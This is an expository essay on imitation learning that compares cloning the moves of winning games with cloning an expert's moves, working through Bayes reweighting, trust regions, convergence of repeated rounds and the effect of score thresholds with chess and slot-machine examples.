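# Cloning the Moves of Winners and Cloning the Moves of Experts: When Each Maximises Winning

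## Two ways to learn from recorded games

In imitation learning, a branch of machine learning, a program learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. The simplest form is behaviour cloning, in which the program learns to predict the action someone took in a given situation. Large records of play exist for chess, Go and many computer games. Language models produce similar records when they attempt mathematics problems or programming tasks and a checker marks each attempt as right or wrong. These records contain a good deal of bad play, so anyone who wants a program that wins has to choose which actions it should copy. One option is to copy every move from the games that ended in a win. Another is to copy the moves that an expert either played or marked as best.

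Copying winners and copying experts can teach a program different moves from the same game. Suppose two club players are playing chess, and on move 23 White moves a rook and leaves the queen where a black knight can take it. Black is short of time, misses the capture and pushes a pawn. White then moves the queen to safety and wins by checkmate on move 41. A program that copies winners adds all 41 of White's moves to its training set and gives the rook move the same weight as the checkmate. An expert reviewing the game would mark the rook move as a blunder and write down a better one, which a program trained on the expert's marks would learn. Copying only winners also discards all of Black's moves, although Black may have played well for most of the game.

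The harm the blunder does depends on the other games in the record. Suppose 1,000 recorded games reached the position before move 23. In 900 of them White played a sound move and won 720 times. In the other 100 White left the queen hanging and still won 20 times. A program that copies all the games will blunder here 10% of the time. A program that copies only the 740 games White won will blunder 20 times in 740, or 2.7% of the time. A program that copies a competent expert will not blunder here if it learns the expert's choice accurately.

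### Terms and notation

A policy π gives the probability π(a | s) of each action a in each situation s. The policy that produced the recorded games is called the behaviour policy, β, and it may be a mixture of many players. Russo (2026) notes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* that s must then include the history of the game as well as the current position. Earlier moves are evidence about which player is now choosing.

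The return of a game is its total reward. In some games, the return is a score. When only winning matters, the return is 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, so the expected return is the probability of winning.

The action value Q(s, a) is the chance of winning after action a in situation s when β makes all the later moves. The average chance of winning from s, when β also makes the present move, is

V(s) = Σₐ β(a | s) Q(s, a).

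In the chess example, Q is 0.8 for the sound move and 0.2 for the blunder, and V is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. These values depend on the players in the record. The blunder has a value as high as 0.2 only because the opponents often overlook the capture, and against a strong chess engine its value would be close to zero. For a policy π other than β, the corresponding quantities are Q^π and V^π.

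Let J(π) be the probability that π wins a whole game against a given opponent. A policy is win-maximising if no other policy has a higher J against that opponent. Always picking the action with the highest Q does not guarantee a win-maximising policy, because Q assumes that β plays the rest of the game. A sharp attacking move may have a low Q because β tends to mishandle the attack, but still be the best move for a player who can follow it up.

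The proxy gap of a policy is the win rate it leaves on the table:

proxy gap of π = max J − J(π),

where max J is the win probability of a win-maximising policy. The word "proxy" refers to the training target, since cloning minimises an error of prediction and uses it as a stand-in for winning. For the single decision at move 23, with β making every other move, the policy that copies winners wins 78.4% of the time and the policy that always plays the sound move wins 80%. The difference is 1.6 percentage points. The gap for the whole game also includes whatever a better player would gain on all the other moves.

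Transitions are deterministic if the learner's actions fully determine what happens next. Chess transitions are not deterministic from the learner's side, because the opponent replies between the learner's moves. Text generation does have deterministic transitions. In Russo's translation to language models, the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the new situation is the old text with that token added. Coverage is the extent to which the records contain the good actions and the situations they lead to. Offline reinforcement learning, the main alternative to cloning, also learns from records alone, but it usually estimates action values and favours the actions with the highest estimates.

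### Three procedures

The cloning methods use the same loss, which adds −log π(a | s) for each pair of a situation s and an action a in the training set. This term is near zero when π(a | s), the probability the policy gives to a in s, is close to 1, and large when it is close to 0. The methods differ in which pairs the training set includes and in what the policy receives as input besides s.

Filtered cloning uses the results of the games as its only guide:

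1. Collect games that β played, together with their results.
2. Discard every game that did not end in success.
3. List each situation s and the action a that the winner took in it.
4. Choose π to minimise the sum of −log π(a | s) over the list.

Cloning winners requires little from the data, because nobody has to judge individual moves. The policy is trained to predict what winners did, and with unlimited data the best possible prediction is each action's share among the won games, β(a | s) Q(s, a) / V(s). When the return is a score, somebody also has to choose a cut-off for success. Emmons, Eysenbach and colleagues (2021), in *RvS*, cloned the top 10% of recorded runs on simulated kitchen and locomotion tasks, and every successful run on a maze task where the reward was 1 or 0. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2021), in *Decision Transformer*, tried several percentages and noted that finding the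 best one requires testing the resulting policies in the environment. A very high cut-off can select for lucky games.

Outcome-conditioned cloning keeps the losses and tells the policy how each game ended:

1. Collect games that β played, won and lost alike.
2. Attach to each situation s the outcome ω that followed it.
3. Choose π to minimise the sum of −log π(a | s, ω) over all the games.
4. At test time, set ω to "win" and play the actions that π then predicts.

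This training loss rewards accurate prediction of losers' moves as well as winners'. If every game ends in a win or a loss and the policy fits the data perfectly, conditioning it on a win gives the same policy as the filtered clone, namely the distribution of β's actions in games that β went on to win. In practice, the two differ because a single network now has to represent both good and bad play. Emmons and colleagues gave this as the reason their best networks were generally larger than those usual in imitation learning. The outcome can also be the return still to come, as in Decision Transformer, where the program subtracts each reward from the target return as it is received.

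Expert cloning replaces the results with a judge:

1. Choose a set of situations, from the expert's own games or from anyone's.
2. Record the expert's action in each one, which is the move the expert played or marked as best.
3. Choose π to minimise the sum of −log π(a | s) over these pairs.

Cloning an expert's moves doesn't require game results, but it does require a strong player, an engine or a stronger model to supply a move for every position in the training set. The loss rewards the program for matching the expert's moves, including the expert's mistakes. The choice of games also affects which positions the program learns from. A strong player rarely hangs a queen, so a program trained only on that player's own games will see few positions in which it must play on without one. If the expert instead annotates the games of club players, the training set will contain many such positions.

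None of the three losses contains J. Each counts every recorded action equally, so it penalises a policy as much for failing to predict which of two equally good developing moves was played as for failing to predict the only move that saves the game. A policy can therefore predict very well on average and still have a large proxy gap if its few errors fall in the positions that decide games.

### Where the methods come from

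Filtered cloning grew out of work on fitting policies to weighted examples. Dayan and Hinton (1997), in *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, analysed a learning rule Hinton published in 1989. They related the rule to expectation-maximisation, a standard procedure for fitting statistical models with hidden variables, and identified circumstances in which the rule is guaranteed to raise the mean return even when it changes the policy a lot in one step. Peters and Schaal (2007), in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*, built on this result to control simulated robot arms. Their program tried motor commands, gave each one a weight that depended on its reward, and fitted a new policy to the commands by weighted regression. If the weight is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, this method is filtered cloning for a task with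 a single decision.

*Reinforcement Learning Upside Down* (Schmidhuber, 2019) uses the outcome as an input to the program instead of as a weight on the training examples. The program takes a command such as "get this much reward within this much time" and learns from its own past which actions fit which commands. Any stretch of past experience can serve as an example of the command it fulfilled, so by Schmidhuber's count a single trial of 1,000 steps yields roughly half a million training examples. Chen and colleagues later applied the idea to the transformer, the type of network behind current language models. In a small demonstration, they trained it only on random walks through a graph, asked for the highest possible return, and obtained shortest paths. This was an easy case because the graph's transitions are deterministic.

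Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the filter to a language model's own reasoning. The model writes out its reasoning for a set of questions, and the program keeps the attempts that reach the correct answer. The original model is trained on those attempts, and the newly trained model then writes the next round. *STaR* explicitly assumes that reasoning that leads to a correct answer is better than reasoning that does not. This is plausible on average, but it fails for a particular step in the chess game above. Zelikman, Wu and colleagues also found that the cycle stalls because problems the model never solves contribute nothing to its training, so they added a second pass in which the model sees the correct answer and reasons back from it.

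Russo treats these methods, from Schmidhuber's commands to STaR, as versions of one operation, which is to act as the behaviour policy would have acted given that it eventually succeeded.

### Current use

Developers of language models usually call filtered cloning rejection-sampling fine-tuning. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes it as a standard way to train agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. One example is the weather-reporting system in *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), in which two models, with 4 billion and 27 billion parameters, answered questions by writing code and calling tools. The smaller model earned full credit using the required tool in 31.7% of its runs, and the larger one did so in 55.0%. Each model's training set contains at most two successful runs per question. Runs with fewer execution errors take priority, but a successful run in which the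 model wrote faulty code and then fixed it is still eligible, just as White's game still counts as a win.

Other pipelines apply the filter to an expert's games. For *Marathoner* (2026), the much stronger model Kimi K3 attempted a large pool of computer tasks, and a 9-billion-parameter model was then trained on the 40,820 attempts that succeeded. This is expert cloning with a filter that removes the expert's failures but keeps any poor steps the expert recovered from.

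Some developers now avoid training the model to copy the blunder itself. *GLM-5* (2026), the technical report on a large language model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI, describes training runs in which the erroneous segments stay in the text but do not count towards the loss. In the chess game, the model would still see the rook move and learn the queen's escape, but it would not be trained to copy the rook move. Somebody or something has to find the bad moves, so the method requires some of the extra work involved in expert cloning. *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* uses a second language model to mark each step as worth copying or not, which also allows it to recover good steps from failed runs. The paper reports a manual review of 20 runs in which no more than 24% of the steps were mistakes, even in the failed runs.

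## What cloning the winners computes

Filtered cloning favours good moves without estimating how good they are. It does so because good moves make up a larger share of the moves in won games than in all games. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives the exact size of this effect.

### From Bayes' rule to a higher win rate

Take all the recorded games that reached a situation s. The player chose action a in a share β(a | s) of them and went on to win a share Q(s, a) of those. Games with both the action and a win therefore make up β(a | s) Q(s, a) of the total, and games with a win after any action make up V(s). A clone with unlimited data and a perfect fit plays each action as often as it occurs among the wins:

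π₊(a | s) = P(a | s, win) = β(a | s) Q(s, a) / V(s).

π₊ stands for this ideal clone. Cloning multiplies the probability of each move by Q/V, so moves that win more often than average become more likely and moves that win less often become less likely. In the chess example, the factor is 0.8/0.74 for the sound move and 0.2/0.74 for the blunder. Q is at most 1, so the factor is at most 1/V. Where the players already win 74% of the time, one round of cloning makes a move at most 1.35 times as likely. *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal* (Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues, 2022) derives the same reweighting for outcome-conditioned cloning and proves that, for a single goal, the cloned policy does at least as well as the policy that produced the data.

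To find the gain at s, let the clone choose the present move and let β play the rest of the game. The chance of winning is then

Σₐ π₊(a | s) Q(s, a) = Σₐ β(a | s) Q(s, a)² / V(s).

V(s) is the average of Q when β chooses the move. Subtracting it leaves the average of the squares minus the square of the average, all divided by V(s), and that difference is a variance:

one-step gain at s = Var(Q) / V(s).

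Var(Q) measures how much Q varies among the moves that β plays at s. A variance is never negative, so copying the winners cannot lower the chance of winning at this move, and it leaves the chance unchanged only if all of β's moves win equally often. At move 23 of the chess game the variance is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.6² = 0.0324. Dividing by 0.74 gives a gain of 4.4 percentage points, which raises White's chance of winning from 74% to 78.4%.

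The clone has to choose all the moves, of course. Suppose it chooses two and β plays on from there. At the second move the clone again does at least as well as β would have done, so this mixture wins at least as often as the mixture in which the clone chose only one move. Repeating the argument up to the end of the game shows that the clone's chance of winning from any situation is at least V(s) + Var(Q)/V(s). Russo also gives the exact gain over a whole game,

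J(π₊) − J(β) = Σₛ d(s) Var(Q) / V(s),

where d(s) is the average number of times per game that the clone reaches s. The guarantee applies against the opponents in the record, since their mistakes are part of Q.

### A cautious step

Dividing the one-step gain by V(s) gives the relative gain, Var(Q)/V(s)². Russo calls this quantity the action influence. It is large when β's choice of move strongly affects the result, and zero when β always plays the same move or the choice makes no difference.

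The action influence also equals the distance between the clone and β on a scale that statisticians call the chi-squared divergence:

χ²(π₊ ‖ β) = Σₐ (π₊(a | s) − β(a | s))² / β(a | s).

This follows from the formula for the clone, which implies that π₊/β − 1 = (Q − V)/V for every move. Squaring both sides and averaging over β's moves gives the chi-squared divergence on the left and the action influence on the right. The relative gain, the size of the policy change and the action influence are therefore equal in every situation. At move 23 all three are 0.059, so White's chance of winning rises by 5.9% of its old value.

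Many reinforcement learning algorithms limit how far a policy can move in one update, because their estimates come from the old policy's games and become less reliable as the new policy moves away from it. The set of permitted policies is called the trust region. In the algorithm Trust Region Policy Optimization, the user chooses the region's size. Russo proved that filtered cloning implicitly solves a problem of the same form, in which the recorded games determine the size. The permitted policies are those whose chi-squared distance from β, summed over the situations in an average won game, is no more than the action influence summed in the same way. Among these policies, π₊ has the largest first-order gain, which is the gain calculated as if the new policy reached the same situations as β.

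A chi-squared trust region tightly limits how much a new policy can favour rare moves, because each term in the distance has β(a | s) in the denominator. If β plays a move with probability δ and the distance may not exceed c, the new policy can play that move with probability at most about δ + √(cδ). For a move that β plays once in 10,000 games, with c = 1, the ceiling is about 1%. A limit of 1 on the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a more common measure of how far one policy has moved from another, would allow about 15%. Dropping moves adds much less to the chi-squared distance, so a policy can concentrate on one move and stay close to β if β already played that move often.

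This caution is useful when there is little evidence. If we added one game to the 1,000 in the chess example, in which White retreated a knight at move 23 and won, the retreat would have a 100% win rate. A program that picked the move with the highest observed win rate would then play it every time, while the filtered clone would play it once in 741 games. If the retreat is the best move, the clone's caution is a disadvantage, because it almost never plays it.

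Russo's identity also gives developers a way to check a clone before using it. The chi-squared distance depends only on the two policies' move probabilities, so a developer can measure it on won games held back from training, without playing new ones. A small distance means the clone has improved little on the original policy. A large distance is weaker evidence of improvement, because the identity applies to the ideal clone, and a badly fitted network can differ greatly from the original without playing better. Russo acknowledges that how well the measure works in large training runs is an open question.

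### Three small games

Russo illustrates the drawback of caution with a two-armed slot machine. One arm wins with probability 0.495 and the other with probability 0.505, and β pulls each half the time. The clone pulls the better arm 50.5% of the time, which raises the win rate from 0.5 to 0.50005. Always pulling the better arm would win with probability 0.505, so one round of cloning closes 1% of the gap. The data could support a much better policy. After about 20,000 pulls of each arm, the expected difference between the two observed win rates is twice its standard error, so a program that compared them would usually pick the better arm and could then play it every time.

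Repeating the procedure helps, but slowly. Each round multiplies the odds of pulling the better arm by 0.505/0.495, or about 1.02. Reaching 90% requires odds of 9 to 1, which takes ln 9 / ln 1.0202, or about 110 rounds.

Cloning the winners has a different problem when β rarely plays the good move. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) describes a single decision between two moves. The good move wins with probability 1 − ε, and β plays it with probability ε. The bad move wins with probability ε, and β plays it the rest of the time. If ε is 0.01, wins with the good move make up 0.01 × 0.99 of all games, and wins with the bad move make up 0.99 × 0.01. These shares are equal, so the clone plays each move half the time and wins with probability 0.5, while the best policy wins with probability 0.99.

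The clone's win rate is still about 25 times that of the recorded players, who won only 1.98% of their games. The action influence is therefore 24, yet the proxy gap is 0.49. A large improvement over β is little evidence of how close the clone is to the best policy. Outcome-conditioned cloning cannot avoid the problem either, as Brandfonbrener and colleagues point out, because the only possible returns are 0 and 1 and the program already conditions on 1.

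Neither of these games has a second move. Suppose a player chooses between a sharp move and a quiet one. The sharp move wins if the player finds the right follow-up and loses otherwise, and the recorded players find it 30% of the time. The quiet move wins 50% of the time whatever follows. The recorded players choose each move half the time.

For these players, the sharp move has a Q of 0.3, the quiet move has a Q of 0.5, and V is 0.4. The clone plays the sharp move with probability 0.5 × 0.3 / 0.4 = 0.375, less often than the players did. After a sharp move, though, every won game contains the right follow-up, so the clone always finds it. Its win rate is

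0.375 × 1 + 0.625 × 0.5 = 0.6875.

The best policy plays the sharp move every time and wins every game. The clone falls short because its probability of playing the sharp move depends on how well the recorded players followed it up, even though the clone itself follows it up perfectly. Russo's formula splits the clone's improvement between the opening choice and the follow-up. The opening choice contributes 0.01/0.4 = 0.025. The follow-up contributes 0.21/0.3 = 0.7 each time the clone reaches it. The clone reaches it in 37.5% of games, so this adds 0.2625. Adding both contributions to the original win rate of 0.4 gives the clone's win rate of 0.6875.

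A user might have the clone always play its most likely move instead of sampling moves from its learned probabilities. In the slot-machine game, this always picks the better arm. In the game with the sharp move, it lowers the win rate from 0.6875 to 0.5, because the most likely opening move is the quiet one. The theory guarantees an improvement only when the clone samples. Its most likely move is the one with the highest β × Q, so a move may rank first just because it is popular.

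### When one round is enough

One round of filtered cloning produces a win-maximising policy under these conditions:

- the transitions are deterministic;
- the finished game fixes the result;
- every game ends;
- β wins at least occasionally from each starting position;
- the clone fits the won games exactly.

The proof follows a single game from a start where V is positive. The clone plays only moves with a positive Q, because the formula for π₊ gives every other move a probability of zero. With deterministic transitions, a move leads to only one new situation s′, so Q(s, a) equals V(s′), and V(s′) is also positive. The same holds at each later move, so the game must end in a situation with a positive V. V at the end of a game is either 1 (a win) or 0, so the clone wins every game it plays, and no policy can do better.

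With V(s′) in place of Q(s, a), the probability that the clone plays a given winning game is the product of the factors β(a | s) V(s′) / V(s). Each V in a numerator cancels with the V in the next denominator, leaving the game's probability under β divided by V at the start. This is the game's share of β's wins, so the clone plays only winning games, in the same proportions as they occur among β's wins. Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove a similar result for cloning that conditions on the best achievable score.

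Text generation meets the condition on transitions. If a checker always gives the same answer the same mark, a language model that solves a question once in 1,000 attempts would solve it every time after one perfect round of cloning. The proof covers only training questions that the model has solved at least once, and does not extend to new questions.

A perfect fit is also a demanding condition. Let Δ be the amount by which a trained network's loss, added up over a whole game, exceeds the lowest possible loss. Russo proved that the network's win rate differs from the ideal clone's by at most √(MΔ/2). M is the largest ratio, in any situation, of how often the clone reaches it to how often β's won games reach it, and it equals 1 when transitions are deterministic. With M = 1 and Δ = 0.02, the win rate could be up to 10 percentage points lower than the ideal clone's. For an answer of 1,000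 tokens, this Δ is an average excess loss of only 0.00002 per token.

The step from Q to V in the proof fails when the game involves chance. A move can then lead to several new situations, and Q, the average of their values, can be positive even if some of them are hopeless. In the game with the sharp move, every win that includes the quiet move also includes a lucky result. The clone copies the quiet move but gets the lucky result only half the time. Russo warns against confusing the situations that appear in won games with those the clone will meet, because won games reflect good luck as well as good moves.

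Even a very small amount of chance can make cloning the winners much less effective. With ε = 0.01, Brandfonbrener and colleagues' game is almost deterministic, since the good move nearly always wins and the bad move nearly always loses. But β plays the bad move so often that both moves produce equally many wins, so a policy cloned from the winners plays them equally often.

An opponent whose replies vary has the same effect as chance. In the chess example, the clone still occasionally leaves its queen open to capture, because Black overlooked the capture in games that White won. But some opponents, including some game engines, always give the same reply to the same sequence of moves. The learner's move then determines the next situation, so an exact clone of the wins against such an engine would beat it every time, though it might do badly against other opponents.

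### Repeated rounds

A developer can let the clone play new games and train it again on the games it wins. The clone becomes the new β, and the values Q and V change with it. With exact fits and unlimited games, the win rates in the three examples change as follows.

| Game | Recorded players | After 1 round | After 2 rounds | After 10 rounds | Best policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two similar arms | 0.5 | 0.50005 | 0.5001 | 0.5005 | 0.505 |
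| Rare good move | 0.0198 | 0.5 | 0.9802 | 0.9900 | 0.99 |
| Sharp or quiet move | 0.4 | 0.6875 | 0.773 | 0.998 | 1 |

Further rounds of cloning correct the first round's bias against the sharp move. After one round the player always finds the follow-up, so the move's Q rises from 0.3 to 1. Its probability, which fell from 50% to 37.5% in the first round, rises to 54.5% in the second and 70.6% in the third. This recovery requires the developer to collect new games by sampling moves from the clone's probabilities. If the clone always played its most likely move instead, every new game would be quiet and the sharp move would never reappear.

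Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that repetition leads to the best possible policy under certain conditions. Reward-weighted regression, which Peters and Schaal used on robot arms, is filtered cloning when every return is 1 or 0. The proof has four steps:

1. Q and V never fall from one round to the next, and they cannot exceed the largest possible return, so they approach limits.
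2. Each round multiplies the ratio of two moves' probabilities by the ratio of their Q values. If one move has a lower limit than another, its relative probability eventually shrinks by at least a fixed factor per round.
3. All the probability therefore ends up on the moves with the highest limiting Q.
4. Values produced by always choosing the highest-valued move satisfy Bellman's optimality equation, and the only solution of that equation is the value of the best policy.

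Štrupl and colleagues tested the update on a small grid of four connected rooms, where the program had to reach the far corner. Across 100 runs from random starting policies, the values converged smoothly to the optimum. The calculation used accurate values throughout, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't test how well the update works when a program learns from a limited number of games.

The theorem requires every reward to be positive, every move to have some probability at the start, and later rewards to count for less than earlier ones. It also assumes that the program stores its policy exactly, which a neural network does not do. An ordinary win-or-lose game does not meet the conditions on rewards, because it gives no reward until the end, and none for a loss. Adding a constant to every reward would make them all positive but can slow convergence. Other adjustments can change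 which policy is best. For example, Štrupl and colleagues compare a guaranteed reward of 1 with a one-in-three chance of 2. The guaranteed reward is better on average, but if each game's weight is 3 to the power of its reward, the gamble has the higher average weight, 11/3 compared with 3.

*On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (Brun and Sun, 2026) extended the result to win-or-lose games. The paper assumes that the number of situations and moves is finite, that the game is certain to end, and that the first policy has some chance of winning from each situation. Repeated filtered cloning then approaches the best policy that uses only moves the first policy already plays. If the first policy never wins from a situation, the method treats that situation as lost. If the recorded players had never found the follow-up to the sharp move, its Q would have been zero,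 and one round of cloning would have removed the strongest opening in the game.

Brun and Sun also calculated how many rounds are enough to shrink the gap to a given size. For a single decision, the number grows with the logarithm of 1/(the remaining gap), and it is largest when the two best moves have similar win rates. For the two-armed machine, their formula guarantees a gap below 0.001 after 346 rounds, though about 110 are actually enough. The guarantee for longer games is much weaker, because the number of rounds grows as a power of 1/(the remaining gap), and the power can be very large. If each step reduces the weight of future rewards by 10%, and the first policy's best move in the worst situation has a value of 0.5 on a scale up to 1, the power is about 98. A bound that large has no practical use, though actual convergence may be far faster. For classical methods that compute action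 values and then pick the best move, the number of rounds grows only with the logarithm of 1/(the remaining gap).

Brun and Sun see some benefit in the slowness. A policy that keeps trying several moves keeps collecting evidence about all of them, but once it settles on one, it learns nothing more about the others. Small changes to the policy also make training more stable.

#### The link to policy gradients

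Developers usually train the clone by gradient descent, a long series of small changes to the network's parameters. Russo considered what happens if the developer collects new games after every one of these changes. Write R = 1 for a win and R = 0 for a loss. The direction in the space of parameters that raises the win rate fastest is

∇J = E[R Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ)] = J × E[Σₜ ∇log π(aₜ | sₜ) | win].

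The first expression is the update used by REINFORCE, the basic policy-gradient algorithm in reinforcement learning. The average over wins on the right is the direction that lowers the filtered-cloning loss fastest, as long as the network hasn't changed since it played the games. One step of filtered cloning on new games is therefore one step of REINFORCE, apart from the step size.

The methods differ once the developer takes a second step on the same games. The first step has changed the policy, so REINFORCE needs either new games or a correction for using old ones. Filtered cloning needs neither, because its target is still π₊, the ideal clone of the policy that played the games. This makes filtered cloning attractive when playing and judging games takes more resources than training on them.

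#### Repetition with several goals

The convergence results assume that the program always plays to win when it collects new games. Outcome-conditioned programs often collect games under a mixture of commands, such as different scores or destinations, and learn from them all together. Eysenbach and colleagues showed that each round of this averages the policies for the different commands and reweights the average by each command's Q values. The reweighting always helps, but the averaging can undo the benefit when different goals call for different actions in the same situation. In their example, which has one decision and two goals, a single round lowers returns by about 13%, and they proved that further rounds can keep making the policy worse. If the only command is to win, there is nothing to average, and the method reduces to reward-weighted regression.

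Random transitions make repeated outcome-conditioned cloning even less reliable. In *Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning Can Diverge in Stochastic Environments With Episodic Resets*, Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2022) disproved convergence to the best policy for a wide class of environments with such transitions. But in *On the Convergence and Stability of Upside-Down Reinforcement Learning, Goal-Conditioned Supervised Learning*, Štrupl, Szehr and Faccio (2025) later proved that the method comes close to the best behaviour when the transitions are close enough to deterministic.

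#### When a move vanishes from the data

Every round multiplies the old probability of a move by some factor, so a probability that reaches zero stays there. With unlimited games this happens only to moves that never win, but with a limited number it can happen to a good move by bad luck. In the game with the rare good move, a record of 100 games has a 37% chance of containing no win with that move. A clone that matches such a record exactly will never play the move again. A neural network rarely gives a move a probability of exactly zero, but a probability of one in a billion has the same effect if the program plays only a few thousand games per round.

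Common moves can disappear too. Suppose each round on the two-armed machine keeps 50 wins and the next policy copies their proportions exactly. Random variation in those 50 wins is much larger than the 2% change in the odds that favours the better arm. The worse arm has about a 27% chance of taking over completely, according to a standard approximation from population genetics, where the same mathematics describes competing gene variants. With 500 wins per round, the chance is below 1 in 10,000.

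Related algorithms have the same weakness. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond variance reduction*, studied the natural policy gradient, a faster variant of REINFORCE, on two arms that always paid 1 and 0. They chose a setting in which every pull made the program more likely to pull the same arm again, even when it paid nothing. Depending on the size of the updates, 5%, 14% or 22% of 100 runs settled on the arm that paid 0, with larger updates failing more often. Mei, Dai and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization*, proved that this reflects a general trade-off for algorithms that learn only from the actions they sample. Such an algorithm can be guaranteed to reach the best policy, but then its remaining gap shrinks no faster than 1/t, where t is the number of updates. A faster algorithm has some chance of never reaching it. Exact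 filtered cloning is faster than 1/t on a single decision, which suggests that the version with a fixed number of games per round carries the same risk.

One remedy is to keep trying every move. Chung and colleagues proved that their algorithm reaches the best policy if it samples each action with high enough probability at every step. Russo also suggests adding exploration when collecting games for filtered cloning. But a plain clone also copies the exploratory moves that happen to win. If 10% of the pulls on the two-armed machine are random in every round, the clone never plays the better arm more than about 55% of the time, even with unlimited data. Reducing the random share to 1% raises that limit to about 81%.

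## Score thresholds, target returns and luck

Many games end in a score, so a developer who wants to clone the winners has to decide which scores count as wins. The developer might keep every game above a fixed score or the top 10% of games, or train on all the games and ask for a particular return at test time. Each of these rules turns the score into a win or a loss. Filtered cloning still raises the chance of a win, but it can lower the average score.

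Let G be the return of a game and θ the lowest return that counts as a success. With unlimited data, the clone of the successful games plays

π_θ(a | s) = β(a | s) P(G ≥ θ | s, a) / P(G ≥ θ | s).

This is the Bayes formula from the previous section, with the chance of reaching θ in place of the chance of winning. If the target is a return of exactly g, P(G = g) replaces P(G ≥ θ). In both cases, the clone gives more weight to actions with a high chance of meeting the requirement, and an action that usually scores badly can be the most likely to score very well.

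### The gambling task

Paster, McIlraith and Ba (2022), in *You Can't Count on Luck*, use a single choice among three actions to demonstrate the problem. The safe action always gives a reward of 1. The small gamble gives 1 or −6 with equal probability, so it averages −2.5. The large gamble gives 5 or −15 with equal probability, so it averages −5. The recorded players pick each action a third of the time and average −2.17.

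Suppose a developer keeps every game with a positive return. All the safe games survive, along with half of each kind of gamble, so the clone plays safe half the time and takes each gamble a quarter of the time. Its chance of a positive return rises from 0.667 to 0.75, as the theory promises. Its mean return is

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × (−2.5) + 0.25 × (−5) = −1.375,

while a player who always plays safe averages 1. The clone still gambles half the time because its training data contain only the gambles that paid off.

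A higher target return does more harm. A return of 5 occurs only after the large gamble, so a program given a target of 5 always takes that gamble and averages −5, much worse than the players it learned from. More data would not help, because these results already assume unlimited data.

A plain win filter also copies lucky games, but luck does less damage because the filter weights each move by its chance of winning, which is what the developer wants to raise. A score threshold only counts how often the score passes the threshold, so in the gambling task it does not distinguish a loss of 15 from a loss of 6.

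Repeated rounds can correct the score threshold but not the target return. The safe action has the highest chance of a positive return, so a developer who keeps collecting new games and copying the positive ones will eventually get a program that always plays safe. The mean return reaches −0.58 after the second round. A program given a target return of 5 takes the large gamble after one round, so its later games will contain no other action.

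### When a threshold helps

Russo compares thresholds with a filter based on the average score. Returns are rescaled to run from 0 to 1, and each game is labelled a success with a probability equal to its rescaled return. A game with a rescaled return of 0.8 therefore has an 80% chance of entering the training set. An action's chance of leading to a success equals its expected rescaled return, so every guarantee for the win filter also holds for the average score.

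On the gambling task, the faithful filter raises the mean return from −2.17 to −1.69. Keeping the positive returns raises it to −1.375, so the cruder rule does better. Russo's Proposition 7.1 explains why. Let the clone choose the action in one situation and let β play the rest of the game. The gain from a threshold filter, divided by the gain from the faithful filter, is then

√(Ĩ / I) × Corr(Q, Q̃).

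Q is an action's expected return, and Q̃ is its chance of crossing the threshold. I and Ĩ are the action influences calculated from Q and Q̃, so the square root compares how sharply the two measures separate the actions. The second factor is the correlation between Q and Q̃ over the actions that β plays. A threshold helps if it separates the actions more sharply than their expected returns do and ranks them in roughly the right order.

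For the gambling task, the formula gives these results:

| Games the clone copies | Share of safe actions | Mean return | √(Ĩ / I) | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All games | 33% | −2.17 | – | – |
| Faithful filter | 42% | −1.69 | 1 | 1 |
| Positive returns | 50% | −1.38 | 1.84 | 0.91 |
| Returns of exactly 1 | 67% | −0.17 | 4.26 | 0.995 |
| Returns of exactly 5 | 0% | −5 | 7.38 | −0.81 |

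Asking for a return of exactly 1 works best because it rules out the large gamble. Asking for 5 separates the actions even more sharply, but it ranks the worst one highest. The resulting loss is six times the gain from the faithful filter.

Russo's example is a slot machine with 100 arms that pay between 0 and 1. One arm pays 0.9 on average, with little variation. The other 99 pay 0.5 on average, but their payouts cluster near 0 and 1. The recorded players pull all the arms equally often and average 0.504. Russo gives the 99 arms slightly different payout distributions, but we can assume they all follow Beta(0.5, 0.5) to simplify the arithmetic.

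The faithful filter then raises the good arm's share of pulls from 1% to 1.8% and the average payout to 0.507. A threshold of 0.8 raises the share to 3.0% and the average to 0.512, because the good arm pays more than 0.8 on 92% of its pulls, compared with 30% for the others. A threshold of 0.99 lowers the average to 0.501, below the recorded players' average, because the good arm pays that much on only 1.5% of its pulls, compared with 6.4% for the others.

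A moderate threshold can therefore beat the faithful filter, while an extreme one selects for volatility. Developers can't tell from the scores alone where this change happens, so they have to test different thresholds in the game.

### Which requests a program can always meet

Paster and colleagues proved exactly when a program that asks for an outcome will get it every time. In their Theorem 2.1, every recorded game has a label, such as its final score. The program learns how β acted in games with each label, given the full history of the game so far, and then receives a label z that occurs in at least some games. The program achieves z every time if and only if, at every step t,

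P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁) = P(sₜ | s₀, a₀, …, aₜ₋₁, z).

The left side is the chance of each next situation, given everything that has happened so far. The right side is the same chance among the games with label z. If the two sides are equal, the label carries no information about luck.

The proof compares the games the program plays with the recorded games labelled z. The probability of any game is the product of its action probabilities and transition probabilities. The program takes its action probabilities from the games labelled z. If the condition holds, the environment's transition probabilities also match those in the labelled games, so the program reproduces these games in their original proportions, and all of them achieve z. Conversely, a program that always achieves z plays only games with that label, so the transition probabilities must match.

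A return of 1 fails this test in the gambling task because the small gamble pays 1 half the time overall, but every time among games with a return of 1. Every label passes in a game with deterministic transitions, because there is no luck for it to reveal. The condition on history also matters. An earlier version of the proof let the program see only the current situation, and Paster and colleagues corrected it after Mengjiao Yang and colleagues found a counterexample.

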